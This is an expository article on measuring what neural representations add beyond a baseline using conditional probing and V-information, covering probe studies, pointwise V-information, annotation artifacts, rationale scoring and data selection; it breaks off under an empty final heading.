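To measure what a representation R adds to a simpler baseline B, such as the word's context-free embedding, researchers often train a probe on each and subtract B's score from R's. The control functions of Pimentel and colleagues work this way. But any information that B has and R lacks lowers the difference, which can hide what R adds.

### Two bits

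Let Y consist of two independent fair bits, so it has four equally likely labels and an entropy of 2 bits. The baseline B is the first bit and the representation R is the second. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) uses the same arrangement to illustrate unique information, which is information about Y that only one source has.

A linear probe on B alone can predict one bit of the label but not the other, so its V-information is 1 bit. The same is true of a linear probe on R alone. A probe that receives both can predict the label with near certainty, so adding R to B adds 1 bit. Subtracting the two separate scores gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits, which wrongly implies that R adds nothing to B.

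Subtraction also gives 0 bits when R is a copy of B, but in that case R adds nothing to B. A researcher who sees only the difference in scores cannot tell these two situations apart.

Hewitt and colleagues give a more realistic case, a representation that records part of speech only where the word itself does not determine it. Few words are ambiguous, so this representation would score below the word embedding and the difference would be negative. Yet it holds the information that someone studying context is looking for.

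### Probes on the baseline and the representation together

Their remedy, conditional probing, gives the baseline to both probes. One probe receives [B; R], the two vectors joined end to end, and the other receives [B; 0], with zeros in place of R. The score is

cross-entropy on [B; 0] − cross-entropy on [B; R]

The zeros are only a placeholder. Any constant would do, and so would a probe trained on B alone. The score estimates the conditional V-information,

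I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R)

Xu and colleagues had defined V-information for a single input, with the symbol ∅ for its absence. With several inputs, this approach needs a separate rule for every subset that might be missing, and the number of subsets doubles with each new input. Hewitt and colleagues therefore drop the symbol. In their version a predictor always receives a value for every input, and the inputs that the observer does not know are held at some constant. The V-entropy H_V(Y|B) is then

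H_V(Y|B) = inf E[−log₂ f(b, a)[y]]

where a is the constant that stands in for R, and f(b, a)[y] is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. They prove that for a single input this agrees with the original definition.

The family V must satisfy a version of optional ignorance. If V contains a predictor f, it must also contain one that ignores the unknown inputs and behaves as f does when those inputs are held fixed. Linear probes satisfy this condition, but a network whose first layer is frozen at random weights may not, because that layer mixes the inputs before any trainable weight can separate them.

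Suppose, for example, that every predictor in V sees only the sum b + r. Let B and R be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let Y equal B. With r held at 0, the sum reveals Y completely. With the real R, the sum is 0 half the time and says nothing about Y in those cases, which leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty. Learning R has cost the observer half a bit. (Taken literally, the published formula would not exclude all such families, because it lets the substitute predictor change with the known value b. The explanation around it and the proofs require one substitute for every b.)

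Under this condition, conditional V-information is never negative, since the observer can ignore R. It is zero if R is independent of Y and B jointly. Enlarging V can raise or lower it, as with ordinary V-information.

A representation R can add information about Y beyond a baseline B even when R alone has none. For example, let B and R be independent fair bits and let Y be their exclusive-or. R is independent of Y, but B and R together determine Y, so the conditional mutual information I(R; Y | B) is 1 bit. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) uses this case to distinguish the information each source provides by itself from synergy, the information that only the combination provides. According to *Understanding interdependency through complex information sharing* (2015), conditional information includes both the part unique to the new source and the synergistic part.

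A linear probe cannot compute an exclusive-or, so it would miss this bit, but it can use simpler kinds of synergy. Suppose that Y is "verb" only when the word can be a verb (B = 1) and the context calls for one (R = 1), with B and R again independent fair bits. R provides 0.311 bits about Y on its own and 0.5 bits given B. Hewitt and colleagues describe their method as measuring information that is in the representation but not in the baseline, which is slightly imprecise, because some of those 0.5 bits are available only from R and B together. Counting them is hardly a defect in a study of context, since resolving an ambiguous word largely means combining the word with its surroundings.

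### When subtraction and conditioning agree

The two measures share the term H_V(Y|B), so it cancels when we compare them:

conditioning − subtraction = H_V(Y|R) − H_V(Y|B,R) = I_V(B→Y|R)

The true conditional score therefore equals the score from subtraction plus whatever information the baseline would add to the representation. This amount is never negative, so the conditional score is never lower than the score from subtraction.

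With mutual information, this difference is zero whenever B is a function of R, because an observer with no computational limits can compute B from R. Pimentel and colleagues' control functions are an example of such a B.

With V-information, B can be a function of R and still be out of reach for the predictors in V. To see this, take the two-bit label again, with bits B and C, but let R consist of three bits: C, a random bit A, and the exclusive-or of A and B. R now determines B, since A and the exclusive-or together give it away. A linear probe on R can read C but gets nothing about B. The four scores are:

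| Measure | Subtraction | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| V-information, linear probes | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Similarly, a deep layer of a language model may still identify the word, as the injectivity results imply for GPT-style models, but in a form that is hard to recover with a linear probe. Subtraction then lowers the layer's score for obscuring information that the researcher already had from the embedding. If B were a linear function of R, linear probes could recover B from R and the two measures would agree again.

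### ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and Liang had suspected that probes predict part of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second because the word itself is easier to identify from the first. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with linear probes, using layer 0, the context-free embedding at the bottom of the network, as their baseline. They studied ELMo, which has two layers above layer 0, and RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT with twelve such layers.

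They probed for five properties of English text: coarse part of speech (17 tags), a finer English-specific set of tags, dependency labels, named entities such as people and places, and the sentiment of a whole sentence. For sentiment, the probe received the average of the word vectors. The results for ELMo, in bits, were:

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditioning, layer 1 | Conditioning, layer 2 |
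|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech (fine) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For coarse part of speech, conditioning halves the gap between the layers, from 0.04 bits to 0.02. So the suspicion was about half right. The first layer keeps a small lead even when both probes know the word. (The sentiment scores for layer 1 must contain a little error, because conditioning comes out below subtraction.)

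The effect is easier to see in RoBERTa because it has more layers. The next table, calculated from the cross-entropies that Hewitt and colleagues list for every layer, compares the highest-scoring layer with layer 12, the last.

| Property | Subtraction, best layer | Subtraction, layer 12 | Conditioning, best layer | Conditioning, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.227 | 0.219 |
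| Part of speech (fine) | 0.212 | 0.162 | 0.220 | 0.213 |
| Dependency label | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Named entities | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.228 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.188 | 0.076 |

Coarse part-of-speech information, measured by subtraction, peaks at layer 4 and falls by a fifth by layer 12. Measured by conditioning, it stays almost level from layer 3 to layer 11 and ends less than 4% below its peak. Most of the apparent decay was therefore in information that the word embedding already supplied. According to the identity above, adding the embedding lowers the probe's cross-entropy by 0.008 bits at layer 4 and by 0.045 bits at layer 12.

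Conditioning did not change the overall pattern across layers for named entities or sentiment. Sentiment still peaked at layer 7 and then dropped by more than half. For dependency labels, the differences between layers shrank somewhat, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

The tables have no margins of error, but they allow a rough estimate of the noise. A probe on layer 0 alone and a probe on two copies of layer 0 receive the same information, yet their cross-entropies differ by 0.001 bits for coarse part of speech and 0.004 for sentiment. The part-of-speech result is much larger than these differences. I would not treat differences of a few thousandths between neighbouring layers as meaningful.

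Overfitting also pulls the conditional probing estimate down, because the probe on [B; R] has twice as many working weights as the probe on [B; 0]. This bias matters less for comparing layers than for deciding whether a layer adds anything at all.

That second kind of decision comes up whenever someone asks whether a model's activations are worth reading. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tries to predict where language models are sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. Adding hidden states to a predictor built from other signals raised its AUC from 0.705 to 0.772. With only 135 families of problems, the 95% interval for the gain just includes zero, running from −0.001 to 0.137. The hidden-state probe looked much stronger against weaker baselines, beating one based on word frequencies by 0.11.

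### Does word identity fade with depth?

If Hewitt and colleagues are right about the cause, linear probes should identify the word itself less accurately in deeper layers. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, tested 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B, in six languages. They probed each layer for a word's lexeme (its base form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense). In English, a linear probe's accuracy on lexemes started between 80% and 100% and fell with depth in every model family, while its accuracy on inflection stayed near 90% or above. In Turkish, lexeme accuracy fell from 95% to 25%.

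The selectivity of the lexeme probes was close to zero, as one would expect. A lexeme is nearly a fixed label for each word form, like the random labels in the control task, so a probe that can learn one should be able to learn the other. Li and Subramani instead take the low selectivity as a sign that surface correlations explain most of the early accuracy.

The decline is not always steady. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes identify the token very well in the earliest layers and less well in the middle ones, then partly recover before getting worse again near the output. A curve obtained by subtraction could rise and fall with these changes even if the contextual information stayed constant, which is a good reason to condition on the word in newer models too.

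### How much of the context is usable?

The same reasoning applies to the words a language model reads. Y is the next token, the baseline is the nearby text, and the question is what information the more distant text adds. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) also asked which features of the distant text provide that information.

They trained models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on about 103 million words of Wikipedia. One model saw 512 extra tokens of earlier text, one saw none, and others saw the extra tokens after some damage, such as shuffling. If L is a model's cross-entropy on held-out text, the share of usable information that the damage removes is

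(L_damaged − L_intact) / (L_none − L_intact)

The denominator is an estimate of the conditional V-information of the distant text given the nearby text. A share of 0 means that the damage did not worsen the models' predictions, and a share of 1 means that the models predicted no better than they would have without the distant text.

O'Connor and Andreas measured this for the first 256 tokens after the damaged text (mid-range) and for the next 256 (long-range):

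| Change to the distant text | Removed, mid-range | Removed, long-range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Cut into three-word groups and shuffle the groups | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the groups only within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle words only within each group | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the order of sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only named entities and quantities | 39% | 31% |
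| Replace with even earlier text from the same document | 55% | 69% |

At mid-range, small local changes remove fairly little usable information, even when they turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man". Keeping only the nouns there removed 20% of the usable information, and keeping the verbs as well reduced the loss to 13%. Earlier text on the same topic is a poor substitute for the distant text (last row of the table), which suggests that distant text provides information beyond its topic.

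The paper's figures include a 55% loss of usable information from shuffling words within sentences at long range and a 20% loss from deleting everything except nouns, so the abstract goes too far in saying that each removes less than 15% at both ranges. These are also percentages of a small quantity. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity (2 to the power of the cross-entropy in bits) by about 4%, or roughly 0.06 bits of cross-entropy per token.

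At long range, keeping only the content words gave better predictions than keeping the intact text. O'Connor and Andreas conclude that this must be an effect of finite data, because V-information cannot be negative. Non-negativity does not strictly rule the result out, because deleting words is a form of processing, and processing can create V-information when the models in V cannot do that processing themselves. But a transformer can learn to ignore function words, so overfitting is still the more likely explanation. The models' perplexity was about 11% higher on held-out text than on training text. And when O'Connor and Andreas filled the freed space with nouns and verbs from further back, the long-range result got slightly worse.

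Training a new model for each kind of damage takes a lot of compute, but it changes the result. Deleting words only at test time hurt predictions badly, even where models retrained on the damaged text had lost almost nothing. A model that has never seen text without function words does poorly on it for reasons unrelated to the information in the text. Conditional probing trains a separate probe on [B; 0] for the same reason.

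This also affects how to read Barenholtz (2026), *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, which compared intact and scrambled context in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B across ten corpora. The benefit of intact order fell roughly in proportion to 1/distance and was still measurable almost 1,000 tokens back. Barenholtz used the models without fine-tuning them, so some of that benefit may arise because scrambled text is unlike their training data. The benefit was near zero on synthetic sequences with no order to lose, but this control cannot rule out that explanation, because those sequences are unlike the training data whether intact or scrambled.

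### A ceiling as well as a floor

A conditional score reveals how much R adds to B, but not how much it could have added. Suppose that R adds 0.2 bits. That would be impressive if the whole input could add only 0.21 bits, and much less so if it could add 2. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reporting both limits. For a numerical property, they are

floor = 1 − E[Var(Y|B)] / Var(Y)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(Y|X)] / Var(Y)

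The floor is the highest R² (share of variance explained) that anyone can reach from the baseline, and the ceiling is the highest that anyone can reach from the full input X. Garg calls the distance between them the headroom. The share of it that a probe recovers is

recovered share = (probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The probe in this formula can take either R alone or [B; R] as input. With [B; R], the numerator is the conditional probing gain. With R alone, the result can be too low but not too high, as in the two-bit example, at least when the quantities are exact. For categorical targets, Garg uses accuracy instead of R².

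Garg tested the idea on small transformers that perform meta-analysis, which combines several studies of one effect. Study results differ partly because of sampling error and partly because the true effect varies between studies, with variance τ². The transformers received each study's result and sampling variance σᵢ², and learned to predict the overall effect. They had to infer τ² to weight the studies properly, because no study reports it. Garg probed for τ² and for log S₁, where S₁ = Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²) is the total precision of the studies. The baseline was the list of sampling variances.

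Garg then changed the data so that sampling error dominated. With linear probes throughout, the results before and after the shift were:

| | log S₁, before | log S₁, after | τ², before | τ², after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional gain in R² | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Headroom | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Recovered share | 95% | 95% | 97% | 95% |

The conditional gain and the headroom both roughly halved, so the share hardly changed. The noisier studies contained less information about τ², and the hidden states kept about the same share of what was left. The drop in gain alone could easily be mistaken for a sign that the representation had got worse.

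The conditional gain correctly measures what the hidden states add on the new data, and the ceiling is needed only to explain why that amount fell. The share stayed flat even though the transformers predicted worse after the shift. Their error at the final position went from within 3% of that of an ideal predictor given τ² to at least twice that predictor's error. The information was available to a probe, but the models did not turn it into good predictions.

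The ceiling depends on which predictors are allowed. Before the shift, a linear probe on summary features of the input reached an R² of 0.63 for log S₁, while the exact ceiling, which Garg could calculate because the data were simulated, was 0.82. Against the exact ceiling, the largest model's share was 78% instead of 95%, and it rose slightly to 82% after the shift. An exact ceiling allows any kind of predictor, as mutual information does. A ceiling for linear probes is closer to V-information, but it is not a true limit, because a network's computation can make information in the input easier for a linear probe to extract.

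### Four published probes

Garg also calculated floors for four well-known claims about what language models represent. He calculated each floor from a simple description of the input, without using a language model. For place names, the description was a count of short letter sequences. The scores below are R² for places and accuracy for the rest, and the place scores are for Llama-2-70B.

| Probe | Floor | Probe's score | Recovered share |
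|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Coordinates of places in the US | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Othello board as black, white or empty (linear) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello board as mine, theirs or empty (linear) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth, trained on number comparisons, tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
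| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11% |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 27% |

Spelling alone predicts a surprising amount about where a place is. The probes predict location much better than spelling does at the scale of a country or the world, but not in New York City, where names often contain boroughs and street numbers. The probe's score there is 0.36, which lies inside the spelling baseline's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37.

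In Othello, a move flips some of the opponent's discs. Garg's floor is a baseline that used who had placed each disc but ignored the flips. A linear probe for black and white discs in Othello-GPT, a model trained on game moves, did worse than this floor. When the labels were relative to the player about to move, a linear probe was nearly perfect. The evidence that the model tracks flips in a linearly readable form therefore comes from the relative labels. A nonlinear probe for black and white also beat the floor, with a share of 45%.

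In most datasets, a statement's wording was little help in predicting whether it was true. But in two sets of number comparisons, wording alone gave 97% and 99% accuracy, so a probe's high accuracy when trained and tested within one of those sets is weak evidence that it detects truth rather than wording. Transfer between datasets is better evidence. A wording-based classifier trained on number comparisons was at chance on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes reached 97%. Transfer from "larger than" statements to "smaller than" ones was less successful, and the probes reached only 7% and 55% on two sizes of Llama-2.

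The probes for user attributes were trained on conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. The wording of the conversations predicted these attributes with 92% to 98% accuracy, about as well as the best published probes (94% to 98%). Because the conversations were written to reveal the attribute, they cannot show whether the probed model internally represents its user.

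These shares are rougher than the ones for meta-analysis. Only Othello has a known ceiling, which is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg set the other ceilings to 1 too, which can only make a positive share too low. The floors can make a share too high, because a better reading of the same text might raise them. The share also becomes unstable when the floor is near 1. For education, one set of probes scored 93% against a floor of 97%, which gave a share of −117%. When wording learned on one dataset predicts the wrong answer on another, the floor falls well below chance and Garg reports no share.

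The floors for text also depend on the predictor being limited. A place name and a full count of its letter sequences contain nearly the same information, so an observer without limits could predict almost equally well from either. The gap between floor and ceiling comes from knowledge of the world, which a classifier cannot learn from a few thousand training examples but a language model may have stored in its weights.

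Most of the shares in the table also compare R alone with the floor, so they have the weakness of subtraction. In New York City, Llama-2-7B scored 0.22, below the floor of 0.33. Its hidden states predicted location less well than spelling did, but they might still have added information that spelling lacked. Garg trained probes on the baseline and the representation together only for meta-analysis and Othello. For black and white discs in Othello, adding the hidden states to the floor's features changed a linear probe's accuracy by −0.001, so in that case the negative share does mean that the hidden states added nothing a linear probe could use.

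## Pointwise V-information: difficult examples and annotation artifacts

V-information is an average over a whole dataset. The same calculation for a single example measures how much the input helps a given model predict the label. Kawin Ethayarajh, Yejin Choi and Swabha Swayamdipta introduced this pointwise version in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. They studied what makes a dataset difficult, so their inputs are texts and their predictors are whole language models fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples. The definition applies equally to a probe on a representation.

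### The definition and the algorithm

The pointwise V-information, or PVI, of an input x with the label y is

PVI(x→y) = log₂ f₁[x](y) − log₂ f₀[∅](y)

Here f₁ is the predictor in V with the lowest average loss when it sees the input, and f₀ is the one with the lowest average loss when it does not. If a dataset has three equally common labels, f₀ gives each of them a probability of 1/3, and PVI depends only on f₁:

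| Probability f₁ gives the true label | PVI (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 |
| 0.9 | 1.43 |
| 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −1.74 |
| 0.001 | −8.38 |

A negative value means the model would have done better on this example by ignoring the input. The input may contain misleading words, or the example may be an exception to a usual pattern. The label may also be wrong. If an annotator marked "a wonderful film" as a negative review, a good model will give that label a low probability.

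Pointwise V-information can be negative for a single example, even though its average, V-information, is never negative. The same is true of pointwise mutual information, log₂ [p(y|x)/p(y)], as *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information* (2018) explains. In the noun-and-verb example, seeing "a" gives 0.85 bits about the label when the word is a noun, which happens nine times out of ten, and −2.32 bits when it is a verb. The average is the mutual information, 0.531 bits.

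The algorithm follows the usual procedure for estimating V-information, but keeps a separate result for each example. A researcher fine-tunes one copy of a model on the training inputs and their labels to get f₁, and another copy on the same labels, with an empty string in place of every input, to get f₀. The PVI of a held-out example is the log-probability that f₁ gives its true label minus the log-probability that f₀ gives it. The average PVI over the held-out examples is the usual estimate of V-information.

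### Difficult datasets

Ethayarajh and colleagues studied two datasets for natural-language inference, SNLI and MultiNLI, which covers more genres of text. Each example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and a label that records whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Ethayarajh and colleagues also used CoLA, a collection of sentences labeled "grammatical" or "ungrammatical".

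On SNLI, BART-base extracted the most usable information of four language models, followed by BERT-base, DistilBERT and the smallest GPT-2. Their accuracies were in the same order, but V-information was more sensitive to overfitting than accuracy was. After ten passes through the training data, V-information was at its lowest for all four models, while accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. This can happen because the probability of the correct label can fall a long way before another label overtakes it.

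For BERT-base, SNLI contained the most usable information and CoLA the least. The published averages for SNLI's three classes imply about 1.19 bits, or 75% of the label entropy. Ethayarajh and colleagues present bits as a common scale for comparing datasets, but this comparison is unfair to CoLA, which has only two labels. Even a perfect model could extract at most 1 bit from CoLA, less than BERT-base extracts from SNLI. Dividing each dataset's usable information by its label entropy would correct for this difference.

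### Difficult examples

PVI estimates are fairly consistent when there is plenty of usable information. On SNLI, the estimates from any two of the four models had a correlation above 0.80. Four training runs of BERT with different random seeds gave correlations of 0.88 to 0.90. On CoLA, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute these lower correlations to the smaller amount of usable information, which makes the estimates noisier. PVI tended to be higher for SNLI examples on which more human annotators agreed with the label.

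In all three datasets, predictions started to go wrong at a PVI of about 0.5 bits. Much of this similarity, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call notable, follows from the definition of PVI. With three equally common labels, a negative PVI means that the true label has a probability below 1/3, so another label has a higher probability and the prediction is wrong. A PVI above 0.58 bits means that the true label has a probability above 1/2, so the prediction is right. The change from wrong to right must therefore happen between 0 and 0.58 bits in any such dataset.

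A single PVI threshold can be misleading when two labels have unequal frequencies. Suppose that 70% of sentences are grammatical. A prediction is correct when the true label has a probability above 1/2, which means a PVI above −0.49 bits for a grammatical sentence and above 0.74 bits for an ungrammatical one. A grammatical sentence cannot have a PVI above 0.51 bits, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag almost all of them.

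The examples with the lowest PVI include some plain mistakes in the labels. Three of the ten hardest SNLI examples for BERT-base were:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | PVI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty five people are marching. | A man plays the trombone on the sidewalk. | Neutral | −9.97 |
| Women enjoying a game of table tennis. | Women are playing ping pong. | Entailment | −8.71 |
| An Asian woman dressed in a colorful outfit laughing. | The woman is not laughing. | Entailment | −7.90 |

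BERT gave the true label in the trombone example a probability of about 1 in 3,000. The label in the laughing-woman example is clearly wrong, but the ping-pong label is right, and BERT missed that the two names refer to the same game. The ten hardest sentences in CoLA include "Cynthia chewed.", which is labelled ungrammatical. The researchers consider this a labelling mistake because "chew" does not always need an object. A very low PVI is therefore a good reason to check a label, but a person still has to decide whether the label or the model is wrong.

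### Finding artifacts by changing the input

An annotation artifact is a pattern that reveals the label for reasons unrelated to the task, usually because of how people created the dataset. To look for artifacts, Ethayarajh and colleagues changed the inputs so that only one attribute remained, fine-tuned a new model on them and measured the V-information again. The table gives the average PVI in bits for each SNLI class with BERT-base. The last column is the average of the three classes, which are about equally common.

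| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 | 1.19 |
| Words shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 | 1.11 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.57 |
| Premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 | 0.00 |
| Only words in both sentences | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 | 0.30 |

Shuffling the words in SNLI leaves 94% of the information that BERT can use, although word order matters for entailment ("dog bites man" does not entail "man bites dog"). The hypothesis alone provides almost half of the usable information, even though the label is supposed to describe how the hypothesis relates to the premise. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses and often used the same small changes to turn a premise into an entailment or a contradiction. A model that has learned these patterns can do well without comparing the two sentences.

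The rows do not divide the original information into separate parts, because the same information can appear in several of them.

To find individual words that act as artifacts, Ethayarajh and colleagues deleted a word from the test examples of one class and measured how much the existing model's loss rose, because fine-tuning a new model for every word in the vocabulary would take too long. Among contradictions in SNLI, deleting "Nobody" raised the loss by 7.26 bits on average, "not" by 4.90 and "no" by 4.46. Even deleting "cat" raised it by 2.09 bits, perhaps because replacing a dog with a cat is an easy way to contradict a caption. The method has the same weakness as O'Connor and Andreas's test-time deletions, since the model was not trained on sentences with words deleted.

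In the CoLA results, deleting "is" reportedly raised the loss by 2.66 bits for ungrammatical sentences, while no deletion raised it by more than 0.27 bits for grammatical ones. One would expect the reverse, since deleting "is" from a grammatical sentence usually makes it ungrammatical. The two columns may have been swapped.

The hate-speech dataset contains posts labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither". The full text contained 0.724 bits of information that BERT could use. When the researchers removed every word except those on a hand-picked list of 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits (68%) remained. The words still provided 0.482 bits of conditional V-information beyond the output of a sentiment classifier, so their predictive power does not come from negative sentiment.

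A slur is legitimate evidence of hate speech, so not all of this is an artifact. But if a model can get most of the usable information from a word list, a high score on this dataset is only weak evidence that it can recognize hateful posts without slurs. Word lists can also be unfair. For example, variants of a racial slur that Black Americans commonly use within their own community were strong indicators of the label "offensive".

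### Why PVI depends on the model and the data

An example's PVI depends on the predictive family and the data distribution. The review "That was great!" would generally have a different PVI in a set of restaurant reviews than in a set of film reviews, even with the same model and label. A dataset that is hard for BERT may be easy for a larger model.

The average PVI of a subset is a different quantity from the subset's V-information. In the table above, contradictions have an average PVI of 1.309 bits, but a dataset containing only contradictions would have zero V-information because its labels would have no entropy. The 1.309 bits measure how well a model for all three classes identifies contradictions, which is usually more useful to know.

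The average PVI of a class can be negative, although the average pointwise mutual information of a class, computed with the true probabilities, never is. PVI differs because f₁ minimizes the loss over all the classes together, so a higher loss on one class can be outweighed by a lower loss on another. The two values of −0.016 bits in the table are small enough to be noise, but a larger negative average would be possible even with unlimited data.

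### PVI from prompts

Fine-tuning two copies of a very large model takes a lot of compute, so Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used two prompts instead in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*. The first prompt contains a few solved examples followed by the new input, and the second contains the same labels in the same order with every input left blank. PVI is again the difference between the log-probabilities of the true label under the two prompts. They tested models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on seven datasets.

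GPT-3, the largest model, had 0% accuracy on the fifth of examples with the lowest in-context PVI for CoLA, MultiNLI and SNLI, and between 97% and 100% on the fifth with the highest. This gap is less impressive than it looks, because PVI includes the probability the model gives to the true label. The model is therefore almost bound to misclassify examples with a very low PVI.

Consistency is a better test, and the results are mixed. Across all models and datasets, PVI estimates from different sets of solved examples had a median correlation of 0.71, but 23% of the correlations were below 0.3. Lu and colleagues also report that the average PVI did not differ significantly between sets, and conclude that the estimates are stable. But two sets can produce the same average PVI and still give different estimates of which examples are hard.

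PVI can be checked against agreement among human annotators. On the first 500 test examples of MultiNLI, annotator agreement correlated at 0.22 with GPT-3's in-context PVI and at 0.23 with the original PVI from a fine-tuned BERT. On SNLI, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.37. For models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, the correlation between agreement and in-context PVI was mostly negative. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the original method for models small enough to fine-tune.

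The average in-context PVI is not a sound estimate of V-information. For GPT-3 on CoLA, correct predictions had an average PVI of 1.16 bits and incorrect ones −7.68. Accuracy was 72%, so the overall average was about −1.3 bits, but V-information cannot be negative. On MultiNLI, correct predictions averaged 2.57 bits. The three MultiNLI labels are about equally common, so if the blank prompt had reproduced their frequencies, no example could have exceeded about 1.58 bits. Prompting does not find the best predictor in V, with or without the input, so in-context PVI is more useful for ranking examples than for measuring information in bits.

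Lu and colleagues also used the hardest training examples as the solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose by 2 points on MultiNLI and 2.8 on SNLI, but fell by 3.4 points on CoLA. One of the CoLA examples was "John wrote books.", labeled "unacceptable", so GPT-3 was probably learning from a labeling mistake.

### Scoring explanations

Conditional V-information also has a pointwise form, in which both predictors receive a baseline input and only one also receives the additional input. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) uses it to score rationales, written explanations of why an answer is right. Earlier metrics measured whether a rationale makes the answer easier to predict. But a rationale can do that just by restating the answer, so *REV* uses such a restatement as the baseline.

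For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the baseline combines the two into the statement that personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. The REV score is the log-probability of the answer given the baseline and the rationale, minus its log-probability given the baseline alone. Two fine-tuned T5 models compute these probabilities. A score of zero means the rationale adds nothing to the baseline, and a negative score means it does not support the answer.

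The average scores on three datasets of questions and one of natural-language inference (e-SNLI) were:

| Dataset | Human rationale | Model given the correct answer | Model answers, then explains | Model explains, then answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| CoS-E | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| QuaRTz | 1.39 | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

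Crowdworkers who judged rationales for 230 ECQA questions ranked the four sources in the same order as REV did. Two earlier metrics swapped the last two sources and gave high scores to the restatements. The low human score on CoS-E also fits earlier reports that many of its rationales are poor.

These scores depend heavily on the limits of T5. The baseline sentence contains the answer, so an observer without limits could nearly always read the answer from it, and the conditional mutual information of any rationale would be close to zero. A positive score means the rationale made the answer easier for T5 to pick out. Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores on e-SNLI to rationales that follow a template such as "A implies B". Another possible explanation is that the baseline for that dataset is itself a sentence of this kind, which may leave T5 with almost nothing to learn from any rationale.

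REV does not measure whether an explanation is true. Chen and colleagues applied it to the reasoning steps that GPT-3 and LaMDA, another large language model, wrote before answering commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% correctly and LaMDA 59%, but their reasoning steps had similar average REV scores, 0.92 and 0.99. Scores were also similar for correct and incorrect answers, because most of the explanations supported whatever answer the model then gave.

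### Choosing training data

If high-PVI examples are easy, a model may need fewer of them. In *Quality over Quantity*, Chen and Zhou (2025) removed the easiest examples from three Chinese natural-language inference datasets and trained new models on the rest. The table gives those models' test accuracy.

| Easiest examples removed | OCNLI | CMNLI | CINLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 80.0% | 91.1% |
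| 10% | 68.9% | 79.9% | 91.3% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 79.0% | 89.0% |
| 50% | 49.4% | 62.0% | 77.7% |
| 90% | 23.0% | 17.3% | 48.7% |

According to the abstract, removing 10% to 30% of the data lowers accuracy by at most 0.76 points. That holds for all three datasets at 10%, but removing 30% lowers accuracy on OCNLI by 7 points. With only the hardest tenth of the data left, two of the models did much worse than the 33% expected from guessing. They must have learned patterns that were wrong for most of the test data, as one would expect if the examples with the lowest PVI include many exceptions and wrong labels.

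Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, compared PVI and four other difficulty scores with random selection. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on the hardest 1% to 75% of three multiple-choice datasets. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best method. To find out why, they sorted the training examples into clusters and measured how much each selection's mix of clusters differed from the full dataset's. Accuracy tended to fall as this difference grew, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Difficult examples tend to come from a narrow part of the data, so PVI may identify them correctly and still be a poor way to choose training data.

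### Moderation, images and online shops

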